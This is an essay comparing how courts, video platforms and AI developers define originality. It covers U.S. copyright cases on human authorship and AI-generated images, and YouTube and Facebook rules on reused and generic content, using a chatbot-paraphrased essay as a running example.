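# Originality as an enforcement rule when AI models paraphrase and recombine existing work

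## What "original" means to a court, a platform and a model developer

Courts, online platforms and AI developers all apply a standard of originality to creative work, but they mean different things by it. Courts use it to decide which works copyright protects. YouTube uses it to decide which channels may earn money from their videos. Companies that build generative AI models (programs that learn from large collections of text, images or sound and then produce more of the same kind) want something related, a model that does more than repeat its training material. A generative model can reword an essay in seconds, or combine facts and phrases from many essays, and the result can meet one of these standards while failing another.

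The word runs together four questions. Did someone copy the work? Did a person make it? Does it add anything? Is it new?

Suppose a writer publishes an essay about a flood, containing the sentence "The river rose in the night and took the bridge". Someone else pastes the essay into a chatbot and asks for a paraphrase. The chatbot changes the sentence to "By morning the bridge was gone, carried off by water that had climbed while the town slept". The person reads the paraphrase aloud in a video and posts it.

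The script copies every event and every step of the argument from the essay, though it keeps hardly any of the phrasing. A person wrote the essay and a person reads the script, but software chose the script's words. The result adds a voice to the essay and not much else. Its wording is almost certainly new, but its account of the flood is not.

Which of those answers counts depends on who is asking.

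| | U.S. court | YouTube | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone copy it? | The central question, but only for protected expression | Borrowing is fine if the poster changes the material enough | Asks whether the model repeats its training data |
| Did a person make it? | Yes, if someone wants to claim copyright in it | Asks whether this poster made it; AI tools are allowed | Does not ask |
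| Does it add anything? | Asks only for a spark of creativity | The central question | Does not ask |
| Is it new? | Does not ask | Asks mainly whether videos feel interchangeable | Asks whether the model can go beyond its training data |

### Independent creation

The American copyright statute, *Title 17—Copyrights* of the U.S. Code, protects "original works of authorship" fixed in some lasting form. Congress deliberately left the phrase undefined. According to the House committee report on the 1976 Act, Congress wanted to keep the standard courts already used, which did not require novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit.

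The working definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). A work is original if its author created it independently, rather than copying it from other works, and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Justice O'Connor's opinion gives the example of two poets who know nothing of each other and happen to compose identical poems. Neither poem is novel, but both are original and qualify for copyright. A woman downstream who never saw the flood essay might likewise write "The river rose in the night and took the bridge" in her diary, and the sentence would be as much hers as the essayist's (leaving aside whether one short sentence is enough to protect). Legal originality therefore depends on how a work was made, which the text alone can't show, since two identical texts may be an original and a copy, or two originals.

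In Feist v. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, Rural, refused to license its white pages to Feist, which was compiling a directory for a larger area. Feist used the listings anyway. The copying was easy to prove because 1,309 of Feist's entries were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. To win, however, an owner must show both a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Rural lost because the U.S. Supreme Court found nothing original in names, towns and phone numbers in alphabetical order. The Court rejected the older "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which some courts had treated copyright as a reward for the labour of gathering facts.

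A court in a copyright case thus considers originality twice, first to decide whether the claimant has anything to protect and then to decide whether the defendant took any of it. If the essayist sued over the video, most of the argument would be about what the paraphrase took. If the poster tried to claim copyright in the paraphrase, the argument would be about whether he had anything to protect. American law also requires a human author, so he would have little claim to words that a model chose.

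### Ideas, expression and derivative works

Feist could use Rural's listings because copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts or ideas expressed. The U.S. Code excludes ideas, processes, concepts and discoveries from copyright, whatever form the author gives them. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of President Ford's autobiography, from which other writers could copy bare historical facts but not his "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures". It also quoted, with approval, a scholar's remark that later writers may restate or reshuffle facts and ideas even when the first author discovered them. Much of what people now ask chatbots to do is this kind of restating and reshuffling.

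So the essayist cannot own the fact that a river flooded at night and destroyed a bridge. Anyone may report it, even if they learned it from the essay. The verb "took", which likens the river to a thief, is expression.

Copyright covers derivative works as well as exact words, which makes paraphrase a harder case. The U.S. Code defines a derivative work as one based on one or more earlier works, such as a translation, a dramatisation, an abridgement or any other form in which someone recasts, transforms or adapts them. A French translation of an English novel may share almost no words with it, but the translator still needs permission. Without permission, the translation gets no copyright at all, and the House committee used an unauthorised translation of a novel to explain this penalty. When the use is lawful, the later author's copyright covers only the material they added. A work can therefore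 be legally original even though parts of it are copied, as when a licensed translator takes the plot and characters from the novelist but holds a copyright in the new wording.

A paraphrase falls somewhere between restating facts, which anyone may do, and recasting expression, which needs permission. Where the flood script falls depends on how much of the essay's selection, order and imagery the chatbot carried over. A script that kept only the river, the hour and the bridge would be restating facts, while one that follows the essay paragraph by paragraph and swaps each image for a near equivalent looks more like recasting its expression.

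American courts have not settled how far copyright protects very short restatements. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the startup ROSS Intelligence for using Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions, to train a legal search engine. One question on appeal is whether a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding is copyrightable, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page that tracks the case. The Third Circuit heard argument on June 11, 2026. MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* reported that the judges largely avoided that question and concentrated on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

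### What YouTube asks

YouTube's Partner Program, which shares revenue with channels, has a test of originality that differs from the legal one and applies separately from copyright. YouTube tells creators who borrow content that they need to "change it significantly to make it your own". A channel can fail under the rule on reused content even if the original creator gave permission or the channel has no copyright claims against it. Conversely, a film scene with rewritten dialogue and a new voiceover counts as acceptable reuse, though YouTube warns that copyright still applies to it.

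The flood video would probably earn nothing. YouTube's examples of ineligible content include videos that consist only of readings of material the creator did not write, such as text from websites or news feeds. The poster might reply that the script is his because he had a chatbot produce it. A reviewer who had never seen the essay would find that hard to refute but would not have to, because YouTube may stop payments to the entire channel if reviewers cannot clearly tell that the creator made the content. The essayist's permission would make no difference, and neither would the age of the material. Reading out an 1850 newspaper report of the flood raises no copyright problem, but a channel that did only that would still be ineligible.

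These rules apply whether or not the poster used AI. YouTube changed its wording on July 16, 2026, partly because of repetitive AI-generated videos, but the change does not ban AI-generated videos, as TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reported. YouTube's examples of what it allows include using AI to visualise a character and a story that the creator invented. Newness matters mostly in the rules against templates, which exclude channels whose videos feel interchangeable or stay too close to existing formats and stories.

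### How a model recombines its sources

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains training by starting from a toy case, a formula that predicts a company's sales from its advertising budget. The first guess might be

sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000.

Comparing the formula's predictions with past records, and adjusting the two numbers to shrink the error, might lead to

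sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500.

What remains at the end is a pair of numbers that reflects the records without listing them.

A language model is a very large formula, with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens so far. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The weights start out random. During training, the software goes through a text, predicts each token in turn, compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Training on any text in the collection adjusts the same weights. That includes two of the U.S. Copyright Office's examples, a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England" and one from a Lemony Snicket novel that begins "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book". To write, the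 system takes a prompt, picks one of the more probable next tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

A model's output can repeat its sources, restate them or blend them. When one continuation is far more common than any other, the model tends to repeat it, as with "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle". When many texts have made the same point in different words, the model will probably restate the point. When the context resembles several bodies of writing at once, the resulting sentence may have no single source.

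It can be hard to tell from a model's output which of these has happened. The U.S. Copyright Office quotes the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* up to "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", and points out that someone who does not know the book could still guess "foolishness", since the context calls for an opposite. A model that produces "foolishness" might likewise be drawing on Dickens or on general patterns in English.

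Developers want a model to generalise, meaning that it learns patterns of English that extend to new situations. They measure this by testing its predictions on data it did not see in training. A model that had merely stored its training texts would do badly on that test, so developers have their own reason to discourage copying. But the test measures the model's overall performance and can't show that a particular output is original. A model that generalises well may still reproduce passages from its training data, a capacity that researchers call memorisation.

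The flood script counts as new when the developer compares it with the training data. The model received the essay in the prompt, as context for predicting each next word, and the essay may never have been in the training data.

Blending also raises the legal question of whether everything a model produces is derivative of the works it was trained on. Three artists made this argument in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. CALI's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a copyright casebook, reprints part of the 2023 ruling. The artists sued three companies behind image generators, alleging that every output was derivative because it came entirely from the training images. They conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any specific training image. Judge William Orrick was not convinced that the claim could survive unless the artists alleged that outputs were substantially similar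 to protected works. He dismissed the claim against one of the companies but allowed the artists to amend it. Their separate claim that Stability AI had copied their work to train the model went forward. On Orrick's reasoning about derivative works, an output must contain some of a work's protected expression, even if it descends from that work.

### Four views of enforcement

People who want to enforce originality against paraphrase and recombination arrive at different rules depending on which of the four questions they start from. On the copyright view, a work is original if a human author created it independently and with a little creativity, and enforcement should target people who copy protected expression. On the platform view, a post is original if the poster added something, regardless of who owns the source. On the measurement view, originality is a quantity that one could estimate,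 either as the distance between a work and earlier works or as the degree to which its maker worked independently of them. Supporters of the fourth view would set originality aside and write rules about disclosure and conduct, such as bans on concealing the use of a model or passing off someone else's work as one's own.

Much of the disagreement among them is about facts. A rule against copying does little if nobody can find the copy once a chatbot has reworded it, and the essayist in the example might never learn that the video exists. The copyright view also depends on how often models reproduce their training data, and on when courts call that copying. Disclosure rules would be much easier to enforce if signed records of a file's origin, and watermarks (hidden signals that a generator puts in its own output), survived ordinary editing and reposting. Any of these rules will sometimes catch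 a creator who did nothing wrong, and the four views differ on who bears that harm. Works that a person and a model made together are a further difficulty. The flood video, in which a human voice reads a machine's wording of a human's essay, is a fairly simple case.

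## The copyright view: originality comes from a human author

Supporters of the copyright view base ownership on choices that a person made and that others can see in the finished work. In the flood essay, those choices are the writer's wording and imagery. Her contribution determines both whether she owns anything in the essay and how much of it is protected.

Judges can apply this rule without much trouble. A test of novelty would require them to compare each work with everything that came before it, and a test of quality would require them to judge its artistic merit. The low standard set in *Feist* requires neither. It also stops people from claiming exclusive rights over material they did nothing to create. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kaiser, Song and Frankel, 2025) describes a case in which someone had painstakingly photographed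 paintings already out of copyright. The court refused to protect the photographs, partly because their owner could have used them to harass anyone else who copied the paintings.

### Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a person could be the author of something a machine produced. Napoleon Sarony had sued a lithographic company for copying his photograph of Oscar Wilde, and the company argued that photography was merely mechanical and left no room for originality. The Court ruled for Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, and set the light and shade, but it allowed that an ordinary photograph might not qualify. It defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin".

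So a person can use a machine and still be an author, if the picture shows what the person decided.

### Thaler and the machine as author

Stephen Thaler tested whether copyright requires a human author when he applied to register an image called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and stated that his software, the Creativity Machine, had made it autonomously. The Copyright Office refused in 2019. A federal district court upheld the refusal, as did the appeals court in Washington, D.C. in March 2025.

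The appeals judges relied on the text of the Copyright Act. A copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and applicants must give the author's nationality or domicile. These rules make little sense if the author is software. Other courts had already refused to let a monkey sue over copyright and had denied protection to a wildflower garden.

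Thaler also argued on appeal that he was the author because he had built and prompted the system. According to Kaiser and colleagues, the judges responded that if a printer jammed and smeared ink in an interesting way, whoever pressed the print button would own the smear under Thaler's theory. They did not rule on the theory because they found that Thaler had waived it, and they expressly left open how much human direction would be enough for authorship. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). The ruling therefore stands, but it is not Supreme Court precedent.

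### Why a prompt does not make an author

Unlike Thaler, most people who use an image generator type a prompt, dislike the result, and try again until they get something they want. The Copyright Office addressed these users in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), after receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI and copyright. The vast majority of commenters who discussed ownership agreed that wholly machine-made material has no copyright, but they disagreed about works with some human contribution.

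According to the Office, a prompter supplies only an idea, which nobody can own, and the software turns it into particular words or shapes. *Taking a Closer Look* (2026), by the law firm Neal & Leroy, summarizes the Office's comparison between prompting and commissioning a work. Someone who only describes to an artist what a picture should look like does not become its joint author, and the Office saw no reason to treat a prompter better.

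The Office then tried to show how much of an image the software determines. According to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), it wrote a prompt that included a bespectacled cat smoking a pipe in a highly detailed wood setting. The cat appeared with its glasses and pipe but without the setting, and the system filled in whatever the prompt had left out. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers later pointed to a shorter prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in form, shade of green and eye colour.

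Rewriting the prompt hundreds of times does not change the analysis. The Office treated repetition as effort, which earns no copyright under *Feist*.

A dispute over an internet character shows how people can confuse effort with control. According to *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026), an image generator produced Tung Tung Sahur, a stick-like cartoon figure, after seven prompts. Steven Stein, a lawyer for the company that claims the character, told NPR that a picture he spent 30 seconds drawing could be copyrightable. He is right that a quick drawing can qualify, because the law sets no minimum amount of labour. But on the Copyright Office's reasoning, the person who typed the seven prompts did not control the image the way someone drawing by hand controls where every line goes.

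The Office argues first that the same prompt gives different results each time, so the prompter can't have determined any of them. Some systems let users fix a "seed", a starting number that makes results more repeatable, and the Office answered that seeds do not guarantee consistency. That answer is weak because engineers could make the results consistent. The Office's better argument is that a prompt leaves details unspecified. A person who typed "celadon owl pitcher" would not have chosen the owl's eyes, even if the system produced the same pitcher every time.

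Better tools weaken the argument from silence too. The government's lawyers acknowledged that models released since early 2025 let users edit an image step by step in plain English, and said that their case did not concern such models. A user could now specify the eyes, then the spout, then the glaze. *Understanding the copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the Office's concession that users might someday control an output so fully that the system's part becomes "rote or mechanical". An American appeals court has already held that a man who gave a printing firm a set of maps and detailed directions for combining them could be the author of the composite map, though the firm's staff did the physical work. The copyright view can therefore accept prompting as authorship in principle, but its supporters and critics disagree about whether anyone's prompts are specific enough yet.

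### What selecting, arranging and editing can earn

According to Neal & Leroy, the Office described several ways a person can hold rights in a work that involved AI. Using AI as an assistant, for instance to remove an unwanted object from a picture, leaves the person's copyright intact. Someone who feeds in their own drawing or text can claim whatever part of it remains visible in the output. A person can also own their creative selection and arrangement of machine-made pieces, or their edits to them.

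Kent Kiersey obtained a registration by the last of these routes. He used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce a picture called "A Single Piece of American Cheese", then erased, adjusted and edited parts of it. The Office first refused registration, but granted it in January 2025 after he argued that his selection, coordination and arrangement met the standard. Ladhani (2026) recounts the case in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* and thinks he would probably have failed if he had simply told the software to make the changes.

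Kiersey's copyright is probably narrow. The closest comparison is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose author, Kristina Kashtanova, wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney. The Copyright Office registered her text and her arrangement of words and images, but not the images themselves. If the Cheese registration works the same way, someone who copied a single machine-made fragment would take nothing that Kiersey owns.

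Two other applications depended on whether a person's own work could still be identified in the AI output. Kashtanova drew a picture by hand, fed it to Stable Diffusion with a prompt, and registered the parts of her drawing that remained clearly recognisable in the result, "Rose Enigma". Ankit Sahni supplied his own photograph of a sunset and asked a program to restyle it after Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, "Suryast", because it could not separate his contribution from the program's. IP & Media Law Updates argues instead that the photograph is directly perceptible in the final image. Sahni sued in California in May 2026.

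### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's case is likely to produce the first court ruling on how much direction a person must give an AI model to be the author of its output. Allen won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair with "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", an image he made with Midjourney. In September 2022 he applied to register the copyright without mentioning AI, and the Copyright Office learned of Midjourney's role after national press coverage.

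Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four images. He picked one, asked for variations on it, chose an "acceptable" version, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He would not tell the Copyright Office his prompts. The examiner agreed that he had added some creative work of his own and offered to consider registering that work if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. Allen declined, and the Office refused registration.

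Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. In his August 2025 motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he argued that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" when it "literally won a state art competition". The government replied that it had never questioned whether the picture was creative, only whether Allen had supplied the creativity. Nothing in the record suggested that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, so at each step he could only accept or reject a whole image. The government's position would be stronger if it had seen the prompts, but Allen withheld them.

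Both sides in *Allen v Perlmutter* finished their written arguments early in 2026. At the end of August, the Artificial Inventor Project's page on the case still listed nothing after January. A ruling may decide less than people hope, because Allen sued under the law that lets judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions, and the government argues that even if he wins, the judge can only send the application back to the Copyright Office for another look.

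### The camera objection

Allen's side complains of a double standard, and the photography cases lend weight to the complaint. Kaiser and colleagues collect several in which courts found creativity in small choices. A dentist took before-and-after pictures of a patient's teeth in five minutes, and an appeals court credited him with choosing a camera, moving in close and having her smile. A New Yorker who photographed a street arrest on his iPhone got copyright largely for his timing. Kashtanova used hundreds or thousands of prompts to make the pictures for her comic book and got no copyright in them.

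Kaiser and colleagues imagine that Sarony grows tired during the session and sits down, and Wilde walks over to the camera and presses the shutter. Wilde's only choice is to take the picture. Under modern case law he would almost certainly own it, but under the Copyright Office's approach to AI he would look much like someone prompting an AI model.

The government answers that photographers own only what they contribute. In a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback, the court held that others were free to use the pose, the clothes and the church behind them. Kaiser and colleagues describe the same limit in a dispute over pictures of a blue vodka bottle, where the photographer had a valid copyright but lost to a rival who made almost identical choices. Lawyers call this limited protection thin copyright, and it mostly stops people from copying the image outright.

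This reply explains why protecting photographs generously does little harm, but not why the dentist has a thin copyright in his pictures while Allen has none in the image that Midjourney generated. Courts could give Allen a thin copyright too.

Another reply draws on the district judge's reasoning in Thaler's case that a photographer first forms a mental picture and then uses the camera to capture it. This describes Sarony well but is a poor description of the man who photographed the arrest.

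Allen also cited a 1951 opinion in which a court suggested that an artist who accidentally made a mark when startled by thunder could adopt it as his own. The government replied that the artist still made the mark, whereas Allen wants to adopt marks he never made. It quoted Allen's concession that choosing a shell on a beach does not make someone its owner. I find the distinction sound within limits, though it also fits awkwardly with the iPhone photograph, where the photographer chose a moment he did not arrange.

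Kaiser and colleagues accept that the standards differ and would resolve this by tightening the rule for photographs. They would ask whether a person's choice foreseeably led to something expressive in the picture. A photographer who crouches in one spot for days to photograph a jumping fish would meet this test. Someone who happens to press the button at a lucky moment would not, and neither would someone whose single prompt happens to produce a pleasing image. This would make the copyright view consistent, but it would take rights away from many casual photographers. It could also help a skilled prompter who can predict what the system will do.

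They also doubt the Office's comparison with commissioned art. In one case, a comic book writer described characters that an artist then drew, and the court treated the characters as a joint work. In another, a man who directed a camera crew at the wreck of the *Titanic* was the sole author of the footage. Courts sometimes count people who direct others as authors, so the comparison can't settle the matter unless we also consider how detailed the directions were.

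### Europe, China and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a work qualifies for copyright if it is the author's own intellectual creation. In *Painer* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice applied this test to a portrait photograph by looking for free and creative choices in the pose, lighting, framing and development of the print. The reasoning is close to that in *Sarony*, but the Court also held that a portrait that passes the test gets no less protection than any other work. European law therefore has less room for the American compromise, in which copyright is easy to get but thin.

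Chinese courts have been more willing to find authorship in prompting. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected an image of a young woman that Li had generated with Stable Diffusion and that a blogger had used without permission. The judges reasoned that Li's choice and adjustment of prompts and settings reflected his own aesthetic judgement. The U.S. Copyright Office treats similar activity as ideas plus effort. The two disagree mainly about which human acts count as expression, and less about whether the author must be human.

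In Britain, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows copyright even in a computer-generated work with no human author, and gives it to whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation. Thaler might have had a claim under such a rule. In a consultation opened in December 2024, the UK government leaned towards abolishing this protection unless respondents could show that it had benefits.

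### Ownership and removal

The human authorship requirement determines who can own a work, but it gives a platform no reason to remove the work. Posting an image that nobody owns is lawful unless it infringes someone else's copyright by copying their expression.

If anything, the rule permits more copying. Neal & Leroy warn companies of a "public domain gap", in which competitors may be free to copy raw AI output that a marketing department publishes. The dispute over Tung Tung Sahur raises the same issue. A game company sued in November 2025, arguing that nobody could claim copyright in an AI-made character, according to GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur* (2026). If it wins, other games can use the character without a copyright licence, though its claimed owners also assert trademark rights.

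A platform may also remove work that somebody owns. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) describes a long-running suit by record companies against the video site Vimeo, which had banned pornography and gameplay videos. An appeals court treated the bans as lawful business judgments, so Vimeo did not need to show that a banned video lacked an author. The court also held that the bans did not end Vimeo's legal protection from liability for what users upload.

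A platform would also struggle to apply the copyright test, because the test depends on how a work was made. The Copyright Office could ask Allen for the unedited image, but he still did not share his prompts. It had registered all of *Zarya of the Dawn* before it discovered that Midjourney had made the pictures. Ladhani expects some creators to hide their use of AI for as long as the standard stays unclear. A moderator looking at a finished video has far less information than an examiner who can ask questions.

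## The platform view: original means the poster added something

YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, base their originality rules on what is in a video, which moderators can judge even when they can't find out how it was made. The platforms check whether the poster made the material or, if not, added something to it, and the answer affects whom they recommend and pay.

### Why platforms object to copies

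Meta's argument starts with reposts crowding out original work. A feed has limited room, so a view that goes to a repost might otherwise have gone to the person who filmed the original. Meta told creators in *Supporting Creators Who Post Original Content on Facebook* (2026) that they should be celebrated, "not drowned out by unoriginal content". Both companies also pay creators, so a copy can take both income and audience from the person who made the original.

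Generative models make the crowding worse. People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). The video-editing company Kapwing estimated that "AI slop" (cheap, mass-produced AI material) and similar "brainrot" videos make up 21–33% of YouTube's feed, as Net Influencer reported. Slop can fill the feed without copying any particular creator, for example with a hundred near-identical stories about AI-generated cats. YouTube therefore has separate rules for channels that reuse other people's material and channels that repeat their own.

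The companies also appeal to what viewers notice. YouTube allows reused material if "viewers can tell that there's a meaningful difference" between the original and the new video. Its head of trust and safety, Matt Halprin, told creators that viewers find emotionally manipulative videos off-putting and may not return to the channel or even to YouTube, TechRepublic reported. This concern is as much about business as fairness. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) noted that YouTube competes with television for advertising budgets and that advertisers are examining the content around their ads more closely.

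Relying on viewers has a weakness, however, because they can notice a difference only if they know both versions. A football fan can tell that a commentator has added his own analysis to a replay, but people watching the flood video don't know about the essay.

Critics add that the platforms helped to create the problem. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand AI slop, notes that the big platforms finance it through creator payments while building their own AI tools. The platforms reply that they object to how people use the tools. Halprin said that the same technology lets one person make more good videos and another run a content farm. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that his service does not reduce the reach of posts just because AI made them (Hutchinson, *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*, 2026). Neither company follows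 this principle completely. In December 2026 Meta announced limits on the reach of realistic AI material without a label (Harrison Dupré, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, 2026), and YouTube stopped paying for AI-generated music (Hutchinson, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, 2026).

### Reused content on YouTube

YouTube defines reused content as material already on YouTube or elsewhere online that a channel repurposes without adding significant commentary, substantive changes, or educational or entertainment value. The rule applies regardless of permission or copyright, so a channel that posts collections of songs by different artists breaks it even if every artist agreed.

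YouTube's examples give some idea of how much a poster has to add. Sports replays pass if the poster explains the moves, while clips from a TV show fail if the poster edits them together with little narrative. Reaction videos pass when the poster comments on the original, but a channel that gets its views mostly from wordless reactions does not. Changing the pitch or speed of a song isn't enough either.

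A reviewer can apply most of these tests by watching and listening, without knowing who owns the footage. Ignoring permission also makes sense if the aim is to give viewers something new, because requiring a licence protects the owner from unwanted uses but adds nothing to the video. It makes less sense if the aim is to protect creators, since a creator who granted a licence presumably wanted the copy made.

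### From "repetitious" to "generic"

A channel can break YouTube's other rule without borrowing from anyone. On July 15, 2025, YouTube changed its name for the content this rule covers from "repetitious" to "inauthentic" and made clear that the rule covered mass production. Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, called this a "minor update" to long-standing requirements, according to Windows Central's *YouTube ramps up campaign against AI slop*. Under that version, a channel was at risk if its videos seemed to follow a template with little variation, or if someone could easily produce many more like them. It was safe if the average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart.

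In July 2026 YouTube renamed the category again, to "generic or repetitive" content. The new wording puts more weight on how a channel feels to someone who watches several of its videos in a row. Each video should also have creative, educational or other value, so variety alone is not enough.

YouTube added two further categories at the same time. "Unsatisfying or off-putting" content relies on shock or emotional manipulation, as when a series keeps putting animals in exaggerated peril. The other covers AI personas that pose as human experts on health, law, money or politics. This second category has little to do with originality. YouTube would refuse to pay an AI "doctor" even if its advice were original, because viewers might believe it.

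A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that this was not a new policy and that the company wanted to give creators more useful feedback. Halprin likewise said there was "no change in our underlying policy at all", quoted in Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*. That is hard to reconcile with YouTube's earlier published rules, which mentioned neither AI doctors nor animals in peril. Either reviewers had been enforcing unpublished standards, or the standards changed. As Search Engine Journal pointed out, the new categories are at least more informative than the word "inauthentic".

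Reviewers can sometimes use the generic-content rule to catch a paraphrase without finding its source. The Desk reported that tutorials may fail when they closely reproduce widely available material and add no analysis or instruction. If a hundred videos already explain the same spreadsheet trick, a reviewer doesn't need to work out which one a chatbot reworded. The rule doesn't help with the flood essay, because it isn't one of many similar pieces.

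### Why a whole channel loses pay

YouTube's reviewers regularly check channels in the Partner Program and those that apply to join. Because they can't check every video, they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and the videos that account for most of its watch time. They may also read titles, descriptions and the channel's "About" section. When they suspect reuse, they try to find out how the creator took part in making the material, so a creator who explains her process in the description gives them some evidence.

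If reviewers find a violation, YouTube may stop paying the entire channel, even though it can restrict advertising on single videos under its separate advertising guidelines. The most likely reason for the broader penalty is that reviewers are judging the channel. One video can't be repetitive by itself, and a reviewer who checks a sample of videos learns more about the channel as a whole than about the videos left out. YouTube also argues that all creators earn less when advertisers lose trust in the service.

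This can be harsh. A creator with fifty video essays of her own and ten weak compilations could lose the income from all sixty videos. The videos can stay up if they follow YouTube's general content rules.

YouTube also has a filter that requires no judgement about originality. In August 2026 it doubled the watch hours or Shorts views that new partners need to receive a share of advertising revenue (Bonk, 2026, *YouTube is making it harder for creators to start getting a cut*). The higher threshold delays small channels whether or not they are honest, and it does little about slop that already has a large audience.

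### Facebook's definition

Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* explains the definition the company set out in March 2026 and currently uses. Content is original if the owner of the page or profile filmed or produced it directly. A Reel (a short video) that includes someone else's material is also original if it centres on the poster appearing on screen and presenting something "genuinely new", such as fresh information, analysis or a substantially better storyline.

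Watching along, making faces, stitching clips together or narrating what viewers can already see does not count as adding something. Facebook also treats a post as unoriginal if the poster only added a border or captions to someone else's video, or changed its speed.

Facebook's penalties escalate more gradually than YouTube's. Facebook first shows the unoriginal post to fewer people. An account that keeps posting mostly unoriginal material may then lose recommendations and pay, though its owner can appeal.

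Facebook gives slightly more weight to permission than YouTube does. On its help page, as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Defines 'Original' Content, Tests Protection Tools*, Facebook encourages people to post work that they produced or "have the rights to publish for the first time". It also accepts "enhanced" versions of earlier posts, with added educational, critical or entertainment value.

### The results so far

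Meta says that views of original Reels on Facebook, and time spent watching them, roughly doubled in the second half of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. It also says it removed more than 20 million accounts impersonating large creators in 2025, and that reports of such impersonation fell by 33%.

These figures are weak evidence that the originality rules work. Facebook chose to show original Reels to more people, so a rise in their views mostly reflects that choice. Judging whether copies still crowd out makers would require the share of all views that goes to original posts, or the makers' earnings. Meta gave neither figure and said only that payout opportunities continue to grow. The doubling also came before the March 2026 definition, so it can't show the effect of the clearer wording. The impersonation figures cover people who pretend to be someone else, which leaves out copiers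 who post under their own names.

News reports often treat YouTube's channel removals of January 2026 as its biggest action against slop. Kapwing had ranked the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels in November 2025, and 16 of them were gone or had lost their videos by the end of January. Those 16 channels had more than 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views in total, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube cracks down, deletes 4.7b views of AI spam videos* (2026). Net Influencer reported that their combined yearly revenue was an estimated $9.8 million.

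YouTube did not remove all 16, however, or cite its originality rules. Its spokesperson said that 11 had violated its policies on spam, scams and deceptive practices, according to ARY News' *YouTube deletes viral 'AI slop' channels with millions of subscribers*. Techyes, relaying a report by The Verge, added that YouTube had suspended one from the Partner Program and that the owners of the rest had renamed them, made them private or deleted them. At most one of the 16 cases, then, looks like YouTube applying its rules on pay. The removals show that channels could reach millions of subscribers under those rules before YouTube acted.

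Google, which owns YouTube, has also published research on finding slop in bulk. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Mathur, Liu and colleagues) describes software that groups accounts likely to share an operator, using signals such as the timing of their activity. A language model then scores the channels for templated stories and inhumanly fast uploading. The system acts automatically on the clearest cases and sends doubtful ones to people. The abstract of another version (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system terminated 130,000 channels in six months on an unnamed major video platform. According to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*, Google has not confirmed that YouTube uses the system.

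Mathur and colleagues require a cluster of accounts partly to protect individuals who are experimenting with AI. That requirement would also spare a lone poster who paraphrases one essay at a time. Their software is meant to detect people who flood a platform, and it would not need to check whether the material was original.

### A licensed compilation

Suppose a channel pays residents to license clips of the flood that they had already posted, then joins the clips together without commentary. The video fails YouTube's test for originality because the clips were already online and the channel added almost nothing. It also fails Facebook's test, which treats stitching clips together as unoriginal.

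The result fits the aim of giving viewers something new but fits poorly with the aim of protecting makers, since the residents agreed to the compilation and were better off for it. A platform might reply that thousands of licensed compilations would still crowd out new videos, and that checking licences would be slow. Both points are reasonable, but they concern clutter and the time spent on checks rather than the protection of makers.

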